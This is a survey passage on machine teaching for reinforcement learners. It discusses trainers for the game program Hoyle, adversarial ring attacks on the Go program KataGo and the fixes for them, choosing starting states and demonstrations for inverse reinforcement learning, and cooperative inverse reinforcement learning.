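A teacher that cannot demonstrate may have to steer the learner to each state with rewards. *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* examines how much this adds to the lesson. The worst case of S(A − 1) steps, for S states and A actions, applied to a teacher that could place the Q-learner anywhere. If the learner has to move by the task's own rules and takes a random action with probability ε, the worst case grows in proportion to

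S · A · H · (1/(1 − ε))^D

where H is the number of steps in an episode and D is the distance from the start to the state that is hardest to reach. This formula still lets the teacher pick the result of each action from those that are possible, however unlikely.

The exponential term comes from a task with a long, narrow path, on which any wrong action traps the learner in a dead end until the episode ends. If 1 action in 10 is random, the learner completes a path of 20 steps in about 12 per cent of episodes, and a path of 50 steps in about 0.5 per cent. The teacher may need the learner to complete the path A − 1 times for each state at the far end. If the teacher also can't choose the results of actions, and each step along the path works only half the time, completing the path of 20 steps takes more than 8 million attempts on average. If the learner never acts at random and the teacher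 can choose the results, the exponential term disappears, which makes the learner much easier to teach.

The paper's teaching method, NavTeach, comes close to the formula above. It first rewards the learner for following a route to one state, even if some actions on that route are wrong for the task, and then teaches the right action at that state. It starts with the states at the tips of the branching routes and works back toward the start. No finished state therefore lies on a route that NavTeach still needs, and it can correct the wrong actions as it works back. A similar proof, based on the travelling salesman problem with one-way roads, shows that finding the shortest lesson for a particular task remains NP-hard.

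## Is a perfect opponent the best trainer for a game player?

In a two-player game, the opponent makes half the moves and so strongly influences which states the learner visits. A perfect opponent punishes every mistake and supplies good moves to imitate, but it never makes the mistakes that weaker opponents will make later, so the learner gets no practice in answering them.

Epstein (1994), in *Toward an Ideal Trainer*, compared several trainers for Hoyle, a program that learns board games by playing them, on three small games. In tic-tac-toe, two players take turns filling a 3-by-3 grid, and three in a row wins. In lose tic-tac-toe, three in a row loses. Achi begins like tic-tac-toe, but once each player has placed four pieces, they take turns sliding a piece into the one empty position. All three games end in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Epstein concluded that repeating the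 same few sequences of strong moves prepares a program too narrowly for real opponents, and that adding randomness does not reliably fix this.

### Hoyle and its trainers

Hoyle starts with the rules of a game and 23 general pieces of advice, such as making a winning move. It looks at most two moves ahead. As it plays, it stores openings and their results, positions from which a player is bound to lose, and opponents' moves that led to a win or draw. It tends to repeat those moves, so it learns from imitating its opponents as well as from its own defeats.

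Hoyle trained with each trainer until it had gone 10 games in a row without losing. Epstein then switched off its learning and had it play 20 games against each of four test opponents. One was a perfect player, which chose at random when several moves were equally good. The other three were the same player with random moves substituted 10 per cent of the time (the "expert"), 70 per cent of the time (the "novice") and all of the time (the random player). Epstein measured reliability, the share of games that Hoyle won or drew, and power, the share that it won.

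*Learning in the Right Places* (Epstein, 1993) gives the results for lose tic-tac-toe, the hardest of the three games for Hoyle to learn. The table shows reliability in per cent, averaged over five runs. In the mixed regime, Hoyle alternated two games against the perfect player with seven practice games against itself. The last two rows come from longer training, which ended only after 20 games in a row without a loss.

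| Trainer | Training games | Against perfect | Against expert | Against novice | Against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect player | 35.6 | 100 | 88 | 82 | 81 |
| Perfect player with 10% random moves | 45.6 | 57 | 91 | 84 | 78 |
| Perfect player with 50% random moves | 87.6 | 49 | 71 | 84 | 82 |
| Random player | 57.8 | 57 | 66 | 80 | 87 |
| Hoyle itself | 71.4 | 39 | 54 | 77 | 78 |
| Mixed regime | 122.7 | 95 | 92 | 88 | 90 |
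| Perfect player, longer | 49.3 | 100 | 93 | 80 | 88 |
| Mixed regime, longer | 127.7 | 100 | 98 | 97 | 100 |

After training with the perfect player, Hoyle never lost to it but lost almost one game in five to an opponent that moved at random. This may be because Hoyle never had to answer an opening outside the centre in these training games, though it may have tried such openings itself. The centre is the only correct opening in lose tic-tac-toe, and the perfect player always uses it. The novice opens elsewhere in about 62 per cent of the games it starts (0.7 × 8/9), and the random player in 89 per cent.

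### The positions that matter

Epstein calls the states from which a learner gains most "key nodes". Formally, they are a minimal set of states such that the learner, after learning only in those states, plays expertly everywhere. The definition resembles that of a teaching set, but it applies to one particular learner, so the key nodes depend on what that learner already knows.

In tic-tac-toe, Hoyle needs to see only this position or its mirror image, out of 5,478 that can occur in play:

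```
X . .
. O .
. . X      O to move
```

The first time Hoyle has to move here as O, it always picks a corner, which loses. X has to take the last corner to block O's diagonal, and that move gives X two ways to win, only one of which O can block. Hoyle stores the lost position and, because it looks two moves ahead, avoids the corner from then on.

A learner can also draw different lessons from the same state depending on which side it plays. If Hoyle is X in lose tic-tac-toe and opens in the centre, it will probably still lose because it hasn't yet learned how to continue. It may then rate the centre as a bad opening. If Hoyle is O and an expert opens in the centre, the expert uses the opening well and Hoyle adopts it.

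Epstein's definition guarantees that key nodes exist for any learner that can become an expert, but it doesn't specify how many there are or where they are. Nobody can list the key nodes of a difficult game, so the experiments can't show this directly. Epstein instead infers from Hoyle's test results whether a trainer led Hoyle to enough of them.

### Errors, self-play and practice

Adding random mistakes to the perfect player's moves led Hoyle to more states but did not make it play better. Hoyle stored an average of 89 items of knowledge after training with the perfect player and 326 after training with one that moved at random 40 per cent of the time. But after training with the error-prone player, it avoided defeat in only 58 per cent of its games against the perfect player, and it did about as well against the other opponents as it had after training with the perfect player. Epstein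 takes this as evidence that key nodes are not scattered at random. Epstein also suggests that Hoyle may have copied some of the trainer's mistakes and had to unlearn them later.

A trainer that errs also punishes fewer of the learner's mistakes. Suppose Hoyle takes the fatal corner in the tic-tac-toe position above. To punish the mistake, the trainer has to find the one good reply among five possible moves, and then the one among three. A trainer that moves at random 10 per cent of the time finds both in about 86 per cent of cases, so it usually still punishes the mistake. A trainer that always moves at random finds both in only 7 per cent of cases, and in 80 per cent it misses the first reply and lets Hoyle win with a bad move.

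Whether random errors help therefore depends on the game and on how many there are. Hoyle's general advice already suits tic-tac-toe, so a few errors can add variety and do little harm. In lose tic-tac-toe that advice is often misleading, so Hoyle relies more on good examples. Making even 10 per cent of moves random reduced its reliability against the perfect player from 100 to 57 per cent, although its result against the expert rose slightly, from 88 to 91.

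Epstein points out that variety can also come from the game itself. Achi has more of it than the other two games because of its sliding stage, in which eight pieces can keep moving around nine positions even when neither player makes a mistake. A perfect opponent can therefore lead the learner through many different states without deliberately varying its play.

Self-play gave the worst results against every opponent except the random player, where it tied for the lowest reliability. Hoyle stopped training once it could avoid losing to itself, but two players with the same weaknesses can draw repeatedly without exposing them. A weak trainer causes a similar problem, because Hoyle can reach 10 games without a loss before it has learned much.

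Self-play worked much better in combination with lessons. In practice games, Hoyle repeated openings it had seen the perfect player use, tried variations on them, and made mistakes of its own. Epstein regularly observed it exploring close to positions from its lessons. These mistakes differ from a trainer's random ones because they come from Hoyle's own beliefs about good play, so they reveal what it still needs to learn. (Researchers also add noise to robot demonstrations, but there the expert usually goes on to correct the disturbance.)

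The mixed regime had the advantage of more games, about 128 in all, but only 28 of these were against the perfect player, compared with 49 in the longer training with that player alone. Epstein also tried requiring Hoyle to go 50, 75 or 100 games without a loss before training stopped, and found no consistent improvement. The last requirement means at least 100 games against the trainer, so more training with the perfect player alone doesn't seem to match the results of the mixed regime.

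The size of the gap is less certain. Each percentage comes from 100 test games, and the 20 games in a run test the same trained copy of Hoyle. The difference between 98 and 93 per cent against the expert could easily be chance, but the 17-point difference against the novice is harder to dismiss. The longer mixed training also raised reliability against the novice from 88 to 97 per cent with only five more games on average. One run needs at least ten more games to get from 10 without a loss to 20, so these must have been separate runs, and some of the improvement was probably luck.

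The results for power are less clear. The perfect player won 16 per cent of its games against the expert. Hoyle won 27 per cent after training with the perfect player and 41 per cent after training with the random one. The perfect player picks at random among moves that are equally good against perfect play and doesn't set traps, so a less careful player can win more often against someone who errs. But after training with the random player, Hoyle also lost 34 per cent of its games against the expert. Under the mixed regime, it won 18 per cent and lost only 2 per cent.

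In a larger game, Hoyle's own judgement helped it find useful states. Nine men's morris has more than 7 billion positions, and Hoyle at first lost every game to a strong training program. Epstein then added two pieces of advice based on the lines drawn on the board. Hoyle won nine of the next 50 games, all after the first 26 and five in the last eight. Epstein argues that the new advice led Hoyle to positions where it could learn more. The steady improvement fits this explanation, but it comes from a single series of games.

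### Dice and self-play

Backgammon players roll two dice before each move, which adds variety that Hoyle's games lacked. The dice can show 21 different combinations, so even two players who always make the same move for a given position and roll will play different games. Lucky rolls can also take them into positions that neither would have chosen.

TD-Gammon, a neural network from the early 1990s, became as good as the best human players by playing backgammon against itself. Epstein reports that it played 200,000 games in about a month, averaging 60 moves each. That makes about 12 million positions, a tiny fraction of those possible. The games were long and aimless in the first week, but then the network improved quickly. Epstein suggests that it had first learned to find key nodes and then to play well in them. The dice probably also helped by keeping the games from repeating a few patterns.

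Neurogammon, an earlier and weaker program, did not get such variety from the dice because it trained repeatedly on a fixed set of 400 games. Still, TD-Gammon got past the stage of random moves much faster by playing against Neurogammon than by playing against itself.

### Rings in Go

Although Go has no dice, self-play has produced Go programs far stronger than any human player. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, describes how AlphaGo learned partly from human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from nothing. It reports that self-play alone was faster than training first on grandmasters' games.

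These programs combine a neural network with a search that looks ahead from the current position. The network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the program trains it to match the results of the search and of the finished games. Designers add some randomness to the moves so that the program doesn't play the same game each time. But in the standard method, every game starts from an empty board, and both players use the same network, so they tend to misjudge the same positions.

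*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a serious weakness in KataGo, one of the strongest open-source Go programs. The researchers trained another program to beat it. A Go player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. In the program's most effective attack, KataGo forms a ring of connected stones around a smaller enemy group. The attacker then surrounds the ring, which KataGo evaluates as safe until it is too late to save. The attack worked even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers learned to carry it out without a computer's help and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

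Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five strong ones that lost to the same kind of attack. All of them used convolutional networks, which build up a picture of the board from small areas. To test whether this was the cause, the researchers trained a program with a transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, and it had the same weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) concludes that self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays only against its equal may settle on a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails on rings. This remains a hypothesis because it rests mainly on ruling out the network type.

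KataGo's developers added the missing states to its training, as a teacher would. From December 2022, 0.08 per cent of its self-play games started from hand-made positions based on the attack. As Go players found other ring positions, the developers added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent. The new versions of KataGo defended well against the original attacker.

These new versions did not learn a general rule, however. Tseng and colleagues continued training the attacker against them, and it found variants that worked. One won 65 per cent of its games against the version from December 2023, with KataGo allowed 4,096 search steps per move. The developers added positions from this attack as well. Another variant, with a larger ring, then won 56 per cent of its games against the version from May 2024, even with 65,536 search steps. A different attack, which involved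 no ring, made KataGo give away two stones as if it could capture one back, although a rule against repeating positions prevented this.

The researchers also tried a more thorough remedy, spending nine rounds training a defender against the latest attacker and then a new attacker against the improved defender. Given a moderate amount of search, each defender soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against the attacker it had practised with. But a fresh attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the final defender's computing power, won 81 per cent of its games against that defender at 512 search steps. It again used a ring, but of a different shape.

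A human who understands one ring can easily handle the others, but the network learns each one separately, so a teacher has to show it many more rings.

Concentrating on new states can also make a player worse in others. *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* is a version of KataGo with months of extra training on the small 9-by-9 board. According to its notes, it judges common positions on that board better, but its judgement on the full 19-by-19 board has deteriorated, and it probably has different blind spots even on the small one.

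KataGo's main self-play program switched to transformer networks in August 2026. The project page describes them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones, and by that autumn the run had produced more than 106 million training games. The project's updates don't mention a test against ring attacks, and the earlier experiment suggests that switching to transformers won't remove the weakness by itself.

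### Starting from the program's own mistakes

Choosing positions by hand requires someone to know where the program is weak. Newer methods let the program's own errors decide where to start. A 2023 method called Go-Exploit saved positions from earlier games and began new games from randomly chosen ones. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, instead favour positions after which the program misjudged the game. They call the size of the misjudgement regret, which here has a different meaning from the lost performance of the controllers discussed earlier:

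R(s_t) = (1/(T − t)) · Σ (V(s_i) − z)²

The sum runs from position s_t to the end of the game at step T. V is the program's evaluation of the move it chose, and z is the final result. A position scores high if the program's evaluations stayed far from the result for much of the remaining game.

Half of the new games start from the empty board and half from a list of 100 high-regret positions. A position with 20 per cent more regret than another is about six times as likely to be chosen. The list can also include positions that the program considered during its search but never played. These have no game result, so part of the network learns to estimate which of them would have the highest regret. After each replay, the program updates the position's score, and it gradually stops practising positions it has mastered.

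Tsai and colleagues tested the method on 9-by-9 Go, standard 11-by-11 Hex and Othello on a larger-than-usual board. It finished an average of 77 Elo points above ordinary self-play and 89 above Go-Exploit. A 77-point lead on the Elo rating scale means an expected score of about 61 per cent. All the methods trained on the same number of positions, but the new method took about 25 per cent longer per round of training with the small networks used in this test. With a larger network, it took about 3 per cent longer.

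The comparison with Go-Exploit supports the distinction between rare and informative states. Starting from random saved positions helped early in training, when the program could still learn from almost any position. The advantage later disappeared because the program had already mastered most of the saved positions. When the researchers continued training a strong 9-by-9 Go program, its win rate against KataGo rose from 69.3 to 78.2 per cent with the regret method. It barely changed with ordinary self-play (70.2 per cent) or Go-Exploit (69.2 per cent).

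Tsai and colleagues also report that the average regret of the positions on their list fell during practice, from 0.655 to 0.296 in Go and by less in the other games. This is weaker evidence of learning than the win rates. The result from a given position can vary each time it is played, and the method selects positions whose regret was unusually high when first measured, so their regret would tend to fall on a second attempt even if the program had learned nothing.

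In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), half of the games start after zero to eight random moves. The other half start from saved positions, chosen because the search either found a plausible move that the program hasn't yet tried or substantially corrected the network's evaluation. These criteria need no human expert, but the program can save only positions that its own games or searches have reached. If both sides misjudge a position in the same way, the game may also end without exposing the mistake. These limitations matter for cases like the rings in Go.

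## Which starting points best reveal what the expert is trying to achieve?

Starting positions also matter to a learner that only watches. Suppose an agent likes to travel through shade, and a teacher wants an observer to learn this. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, draw a map with three possible starts, and the agent acts as well as it can from each. From the first, it takes a shaded road to the target, which reveals its preference. Its route from the second reveals nothing, and its route from the third shows only that it cares about road length.

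Cakmak and Lopes based a teaching method on this observation. The expert always plays optimally, and the teacher decides only where each run begins. The learner uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward behind the expert's choices.

### What one choice reveals

The method assumes that the reward in a state is a weighted sum of features, such as the type of terrain. The learner knows the features and how the moves work, but not the weights w. For an action a in state s, let μ(s, a) list how much of each feature the expert will meet if it takes a and then follows its usual policy, with later steps discounted. The value of the action is then w · μ(s, a). If the expert takes a when it could have taken b, then a must be worth at least as much:

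w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

These inequalities narrow down the possible weights just as the behaviour cloner's inequalities did in the diamond game. The features now add up over the whole route that follows an action, instead of describing only the action itself. The learner therefore needs a good estimate of what the expert would do after b, which it may never have seen.

*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) gives an example with six cells and two features. # marks a grey cell, and G marks the goal, which is white like the remaining cells.

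```
G  #  A
D  C  B
```

White cells have weight w₀ and the grey cell has weight w₁. The discount factor is 0.9. From A, the expert takes the long way round, through B, C and D, instead of crossing the grey cell. The long way must therefore be worth at least as much as the short one:

w₀(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) ≥ w₀ + 0.9w₁ + 0.9²w₀

This simplifies to 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁. The expert also never wastes a step by bumping into a wall, which shows that w₀ is not positive. Together, these inequalities mean that the penalty for a grey cell is at least 2.539 times the penalty for a white one.

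A run from B is much less informative. The expert again goes through C and D, but the route through C and the grey cell would have been just as long. The run shows only that grey is no better than white. If both weights can be anything between −1 and 1, the four kinds of start leave these shares of the possible rewards:

| Start | What the run shows, besides w₀ ≤ 0 | Possible rewards left |
|---|---|---|
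| D | Nothing about grey | 50% |
| Grey cell | w₁ ≤ 0.1w₀ | 24% |
| B or C | w₁ ≤ w₀ | 12.5% |
| A | w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀ | 4.9% |

The run from A reveals the most because the expert passes up a tempting shortcut there, and rejecting an attractive option says more about the expert's goal than rejecting a poor one. The teacher needs no other start. The remaining 4.9 per cent of rewards are exactly those for which the expert's whole policy is optimal, so no further run on this map can narrow them down.

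### Choosing starts by the rewards they rule out

Cakmak and Lopes measure the learner's uncertainty by the share of rewards left. This share is hard to calculate exactly when there are many features, so they estimate it by sampling.

```
1. Draw many possible sets of weights at random.
2. For each possible start, follow the expert's policy and count
   how many sets of weights fit all its choices.
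3. Show the run that leaves the fewest, and discard the sets
   of weights that it contradicts.
4. Repeat until few enough are left.
```

If the expert has several equally good routes from a start, the teacher first picks the start whose routes are most informative on average. It then samples some routes from there and shows the most informative one.

A run never rules out more rewards late in a lesson than it would have at the beginning. This property guarantees that the greedy method removes at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the volume of rewards that the best choice of the same number of runs would remove. (Cakmak and Lopes state the guarantee for the negative of the remaining volume, which taken literally would mean that the greedy method beats the best possible one.) The guarantee is fairly weak, because what matters to the learner is how many rewards are left. If the best three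 runs would leave 1 per cent of the rewards, it ensures only that three greedy runs will leave no more than about 37 per cent.

In practice the method did much better than that. Cakmak and Lopes tested it on four navigation tasks. Tasks 1 and 2 had a single goal and two kinds of terrain, which carried equal penalties in Task 1 and different penalties in Task 2. Tasks 3 and 4 had two goals, equally valuable in Task 3 and unequal in Task 4. The method needed only one demonstration for each of the first two tasks. That demonstration started where two routes to the goal were almost equally good, so the expert's choice showed how it weighed distance against terrain. When the two goals were equally valuable, the best starting points were near the midpoint between them. One demonstration was not enough there, because a learner could take it to mean that the expert wanted to avoid the other goal.

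Cakmak and Lopes compared these lessons with optimal runs from random starts. The learner needed about 16 times as many random-start demonstrations to perform similarly on the first two tasks, and 8 times as many on the other two. Since the expert played optimally in both cases, the difference came from the choice of runs. However, the maps were small and the teacher knew the true reward.

### Can people find the best starts?

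Cakmak and Lopes also asked 80 people, in eight groups of ten, to teach these tasks online. A participant clicked on a square, and the program drew the optimal route from there, so nobody could demonstrate a suboptimal route. Half the participants were told only to choose the most informative paths. The other half were also advised to show every type of terrain and to start where the alternatives were good options too, because a path teaches little if the alternatives are obviously bad.

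Of the 40 people without guidance, 5 gave an optimal lesson, compared with 17 of the 40 with guidance. The table also shows the average share of possible rewards that remained after each group's lessons. The p-values compare these averages.

| Task | Optimal lessons, unguided | Optimal lessons, guided | Rewards left, unguided | Rewards left, guided | Rewards left by the best lesson | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
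| 1. Equal terrains | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 34% | 31% | 16% | 0.69 |
| 2. Unequal terrains | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 54% | 30% | 0.06% | below 0.05 |
| 3. Equal goals | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 23% | 11% | 3.5% | 0.07 |
| 4. Unequal goals | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 39% | 24% | 2.7% | 0.06 |

Only the result for Task 2 is statistically significant by the usual standard, though the paper's text has Task 3, which contradicts its table. But the groups were small, and guidance helped in all four tasks. With the tasks combined, a gap as large as 5 against 17 would occur by chance less than once in 100 experiments.

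Even with guidance, people's lessons were far from the best one. Some people assumed that the longest path would be the most informative, some started too close to the goal, and some gave too few demonstrations. Without such guidance, Ho and colleagues' participants adapted their paths to teaching. Choosing a starting point seems harder, perhaps because it requires imagining the route the expert will reject.

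### When a small volume is misleading

Brown and Niekum object that a small volume of remaining rewards doesn't mean the learner will act well. The teacher also has to choose a threshold for how small the volume must be, and the right threshold differs from task to task. The lesson ends too early if the threshold is too high, and it never ends if the threshold is too low, because some rewards will fit the expert's whole policy, like the last 4.9 per cent in the six-cell example.

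Sampling also becomes unreliable as the number of features grows. If the remaining rewards fill a millionth of the space, a million random samples will contain about one of them, too few for the teacher to tell whether another demonstration would help.

Ties cause a subtler problem. Suppose there are three kinds of terrain, and the expert has two equally good routes, one over red cells and one over white. A teacher that shows both proves that red and white have the same weight. The possible rewards now lie on a flat sheet inside a cube. A sheet has no volume, so the method stops as if nothing were left to learn, even if the learner knows nothing about the third terrain. Brown and Niekum give an example in which the method stops for this reason before showing how the expert compares red cells with grey ones.

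Their own method, Set Cover Optimal Teaching, works without measuring volume. The learner doesn't need the true reward, only one for which the expert's policy is optimal, excluding useless ones such as a reward of zero everywhere. The teacher therefore lists the inequalities that the expert's choices imply in every state, removes the redundant ones and greedily picks runs until it has shown the rest, much as the algorithm for the behaviour cloner picked states. In the six-cell example, only two inequalities remain, and the run from A shows both.

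Brown and Niekum describe this as another (1 − 1/e) approximation, but that bound applies to how much a fixed number of runs can miss. For the number of runs needed to show everything, greedy set cover has the logarithmic guarantee described earlier.

They compared the two methods on 20 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features. Each demonstration was one action in one state.

| Teacher | Demonstrations | States with a wrong action afterwards | Computing time |
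|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 31.4% | 568 seconds |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 seconds |
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 second |
| Random | 17.7 | 10.1% | none |

The comparison with random demonstrations is the fairest, because the number of demonstrations is almost the same. Choosing them by set cover instead of at random reduced the errors by a factor of 15. The volume method stopped too soon, but the table doesn't show whether its choices up to that point were worse than set cover's. Brown and Niekum also tested an expert that always breaks ties in the same way, which removes the problem with flat sheets. The volume method still gave too few demonstrations when there were ten or more features, so ties were not its only weakness.

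A learner can infer more from such lessons if it takes into account that a teacher chose them, as it could with the switches and boxes. Brown and Niekum built a learner that searches for a reward under which the demonstrations are both optimal and informative. If a teacher would have chosen different demonstrations for another reward, the learner treats that reward as less likely. In a simulated task of sorting balls into four bins, it learned from fewer chosen demonstrations than a standard learner needed.

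Both teaching methods treat the expert as infallible, so a single mistake could permanently rule out the true reward. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) assumes instead that the better an action is, the more likely the expert is to take it. A demonstration then makes some rewards less probable without ruling them out. Here the learner requests each starting state, choosing the one from which it expects to gain the most information.

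An earlier method requested demonstrations from states where the learner was most unsure what the expert would do. Bajgar and colleagues show how this can fail, using a grid with a "jail" that the agent can't leave. Every action there is equally good, so the expert picks one at random, and the learner can never predict which. The earlier method may keep requesting demonstrations from the jail forever, although they reveal nothing about the reward.

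### Teachers that watch the learner

The volume and set-cover methods fix the whole lesson in advance, but a driving instructor who sees that a student is bad at parking can spend the next lesson on it. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) presents teachers that choose each start after looking at what the learner currently does.

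Kamalaruban and colleagues study a learner that keeps an estimate of the reward weights and adjusts it a little after every demonstration. The learner raises the weights of features that the expert met more often than the learner would expect to from the same start, and lowers the others. They first consider a teacher that knows the learner's weights and exactly how they will change. This teacher picks the start that will bring the weights closest to a target.

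They proved that the number of demonstrations then grows only as log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted gap between the learner's performance and the expert's. If every demonstration halved the gap, for example, ten would reduce it by a factor of about 1,000. The proof holds only for tasks where the expert's optimal runs can always move the weights in nearly the right direction.

Few teachers know so much about a learner. After every five demonstrations, a second version of the teacher therefore tests the learner from each start and picks the one where the learner's expected reward differs most from the expert's. Kamalaruban and colleagues tried both teachers in a simple driving simulation with eight kinds of road. The learner could already avoid cars and stones but not grass, pedestrians or a lane reserved for cars with several passengers. The second teacher concentrated on roads with these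 three features, and the learner improved much faster than with random starts.

Starting where the learner is furthest behind helps only if the learner can learn from a demonstration there. In another version of the simulation, driving in the reserved lane earned a point, but doing so in front of the police lost five. The learner could only add up a separate weight for each feature, so it could not represent a penalty for the combination. The gap on this road stayed large, so the teacher kept demonstrating it without any progress, and the learner did worse overall than with random demonstrations. The teacher's method worked again once Kamalaruban and colleagues gave the learner a more flexible reward function.

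Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, proposed a rule that doesn't need the true reward or any knowledge of how the learner updates its policy. The teacher shows the run ξ with the highest ratio

P(expert's actions in ξ | expert's policy) / P(expert's actions in ξ | learner's policy)

If the expert would make a series of choices with probability 0.9 and the learner with probability 0.3, the ratio is 3. If the learner's probability is only 0.01, the ratio is 90. The teacher therefore looks for runs that are likely for the expert but unlikely for the learner. Yengera and colleagues proved that teaching this way also takes only about log(1/ε) demonstrations, where ε is now the error in the learner's weights. The proof covers a learner with a linear reward in a task without randomness. For a behaviour cloner, they showed only that such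 runs should speed up learning.

In the driving simulation, the learner improved faster with this rule than with either random demonstrations or set-cover teaching. A set-cover lesson contains enough information for a learner that collects inequalities and solves them to work out a suitable reward. This learner instead moves a small step after each demonstration and can forget earlier ones, so seeing each fact once is not enough. The adaptive teacher returned to roads the learner had already mastered when its performance on them got worse.

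These teachers see a great deal of the learner's behaviour, but in *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (Zayanov, Melo and Lopes, 2023), the teacher can watch only one run by the learner per round. The teacher has to choose two starting points, one for testing the learner and one for its own demonstration. It tests the learner where its estimate of the learner's policy might be most wrong, updates the estimate, and then applies Yengera and colleagues' rule. The table shows the average number of rounds each teacher needed to reduce the learner's loss of reward to each of three levels.

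| Teacher | Loss of 2 | Loss of 1 | Loss of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrations | 16 | 36 | 96 |
| Chosen demonstrations, random tests | 13 | 25 | 49 |
| Chosen demonstrations, chosen tests | 8 | 19 | 46 |
| Full knowledge of the learner's policy | 5 | 11 | 27 |

Choosing the tests helps mainly at the beginning. At the strictest level, it saves only three rounds, while choosing the demonstrations saves nearly fifty. Another teacher weighted all the learner's past runs equally, as if the learner had never changed. It needed 102 rounds, slightly more than with random demonstrations, so an adaptive teacher with an outdated picture of the learner can do worse than one that ignores the learner.

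### Lessons on more than one map

No start in the six-cell example could show whether the penalty for a grey cell is 3 times that for a white cell or 10 times. The difference doesn't matter on that map, but suppose that on another map the way round a grey cell crosses five white ones. If we ignore discounting, a learner that settled on 3 would cross the grey cell and one that settled on 10 would go round it, even though both had learned from the same perfect demonstration.

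*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* extends set-cover teaching to this problem. It proves that even unlimited feedback on one map can be consistent with rewards that fail on another. This happens whenever routes on the second map differ in a combination of features that no two routes on the first map differ in. For example, feedback on a map without lava can't show how bad lava is.

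The paper considers three kinds of feedback besides demonstrations. The teacher can say which of two runs is better, correct a run by the learner, or stop a run in progress, which implies that staying put would be better than going on. All three produce inequalities of the same form as before, so the teacher can mix them in one lesson.

The most useful kind of feedback depends on how much the teacher can give. With unlimited feedback, comparisons rule out the most candidate rewards. They can rank any two runs, including two bad ones, whereas demonstrations of good play can't show which of two bad runs is better. With only a few items of feedback, demonstrations are more useful, because each one implies that the expert's choices beat all the alternatives. On one small grid, demonstrations left the fewest candidate rewards at every amount of feedback from 1 to 20 items, though comparisons had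 nearly caught up by 15. Corrections and emergency stops soon began to repeat earlier information and left many more candidates.

The teaching method first lists every inequality that any feedback on any of the training maps could produce. It greedily picks maps until they cover the whole list, and then picks items of feedback on those maps in the same way. The researchers tested it on two kinds of grid, one of which had lava. For each kind, they generated 50 maps with the same reward and kept 10 for testing. They repeated the experiment ten times and compared the method with the same amount of random feedback.

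On the ordinary grids, the learner lost no reward on the unseen maps with any of the four kinds of feedback. With random feedback, it always lost some. On the lava grids, the average losses were close to zero, but emergency stops were less reliable than those averages suggest. In an example covering all 50 lava maps, the learner lost an average of 0.188 with emergency stops and nothing with the other three kinds.

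The method also used slightly fewer maps than random teaching. With demonstrations, it averaged 4.3 ordinary maps instead of 5.2, and 5.5 lava maps instead of 7.1, so its advantage can't have come from seeing more maps. The researchers credit the choice of maps, but the random teacher chose neither maps nor feedback carefully, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two choices. They also assumed that the teacher never makes a mistake.

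In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environment in which the expert performs. The expert in their model acts with some randomness, so the learner can infer how much better one action is than another from how often the expert picks each. The learner first goes through all the available environments, because it doesn't yet know enough to tell which are informative. After that, it picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

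Villin and colleagues proved that the learner's worst loss over these environments roughly halves each time the number of rounds doubles. This rate doesn't depend on how many environments there are, although the bound on the opening phase does. In their experiments, the learner needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than with other methods to learn an equally useful reward. Some error may remain in an environment outside the available set, however many demonstrations the learner sees.

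## Should a teacher ever act worse than it can in order to teach?

The teachers in the last section mostly changed the states an expert acted in, but the expert still acted optimally. But some information comes only from actions that an agent trying only to perform well would never take, such as stepping off the cliff. Whether such an action is worth the lost reward depends on how much the learner later gains from it.

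*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) includes both the loss from acting worse and the gain from teaching in a single calculation. For example, if a person makes coffee in the quickest way while a robot watches, the robot doesn't see where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. The paper adds that a robot that learns someone wants coffee should fetch it for them rather than start wanting coffee itself.

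### A shared reward that only the human knows

In a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, a human and a robot act in the same world and earn the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants. Both players start out knowing how likely each value of θ is, but only the human knows the true value.

```
1. Chance picks the first state s and the parameter θ.
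   Both players see s, but only the human sees θ.
2. The human takes action h and the robot takes action r.
   Both earn R(s, h, r; θ), and each sees what the other did.
3. The world moves to a new state, and play returns to step 2.
```

Teaching isn't part of these rules. The human has a reason to teach only because a robot that knows more about θ will earn more reward for both of them. In Goldman and Kearns's theory, by contrast, teaching is itself the goal, and a good teacher keeps the lesson short.

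Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the players can play optimally by considering only the current state and the robot's belief about θ. This makes the best pair of policies much easier to compute than in cooperative games generally. The result assumes that the two players can agree on their policies beforehand, which a person and a real robot usually can't.

### Paperclips and staples

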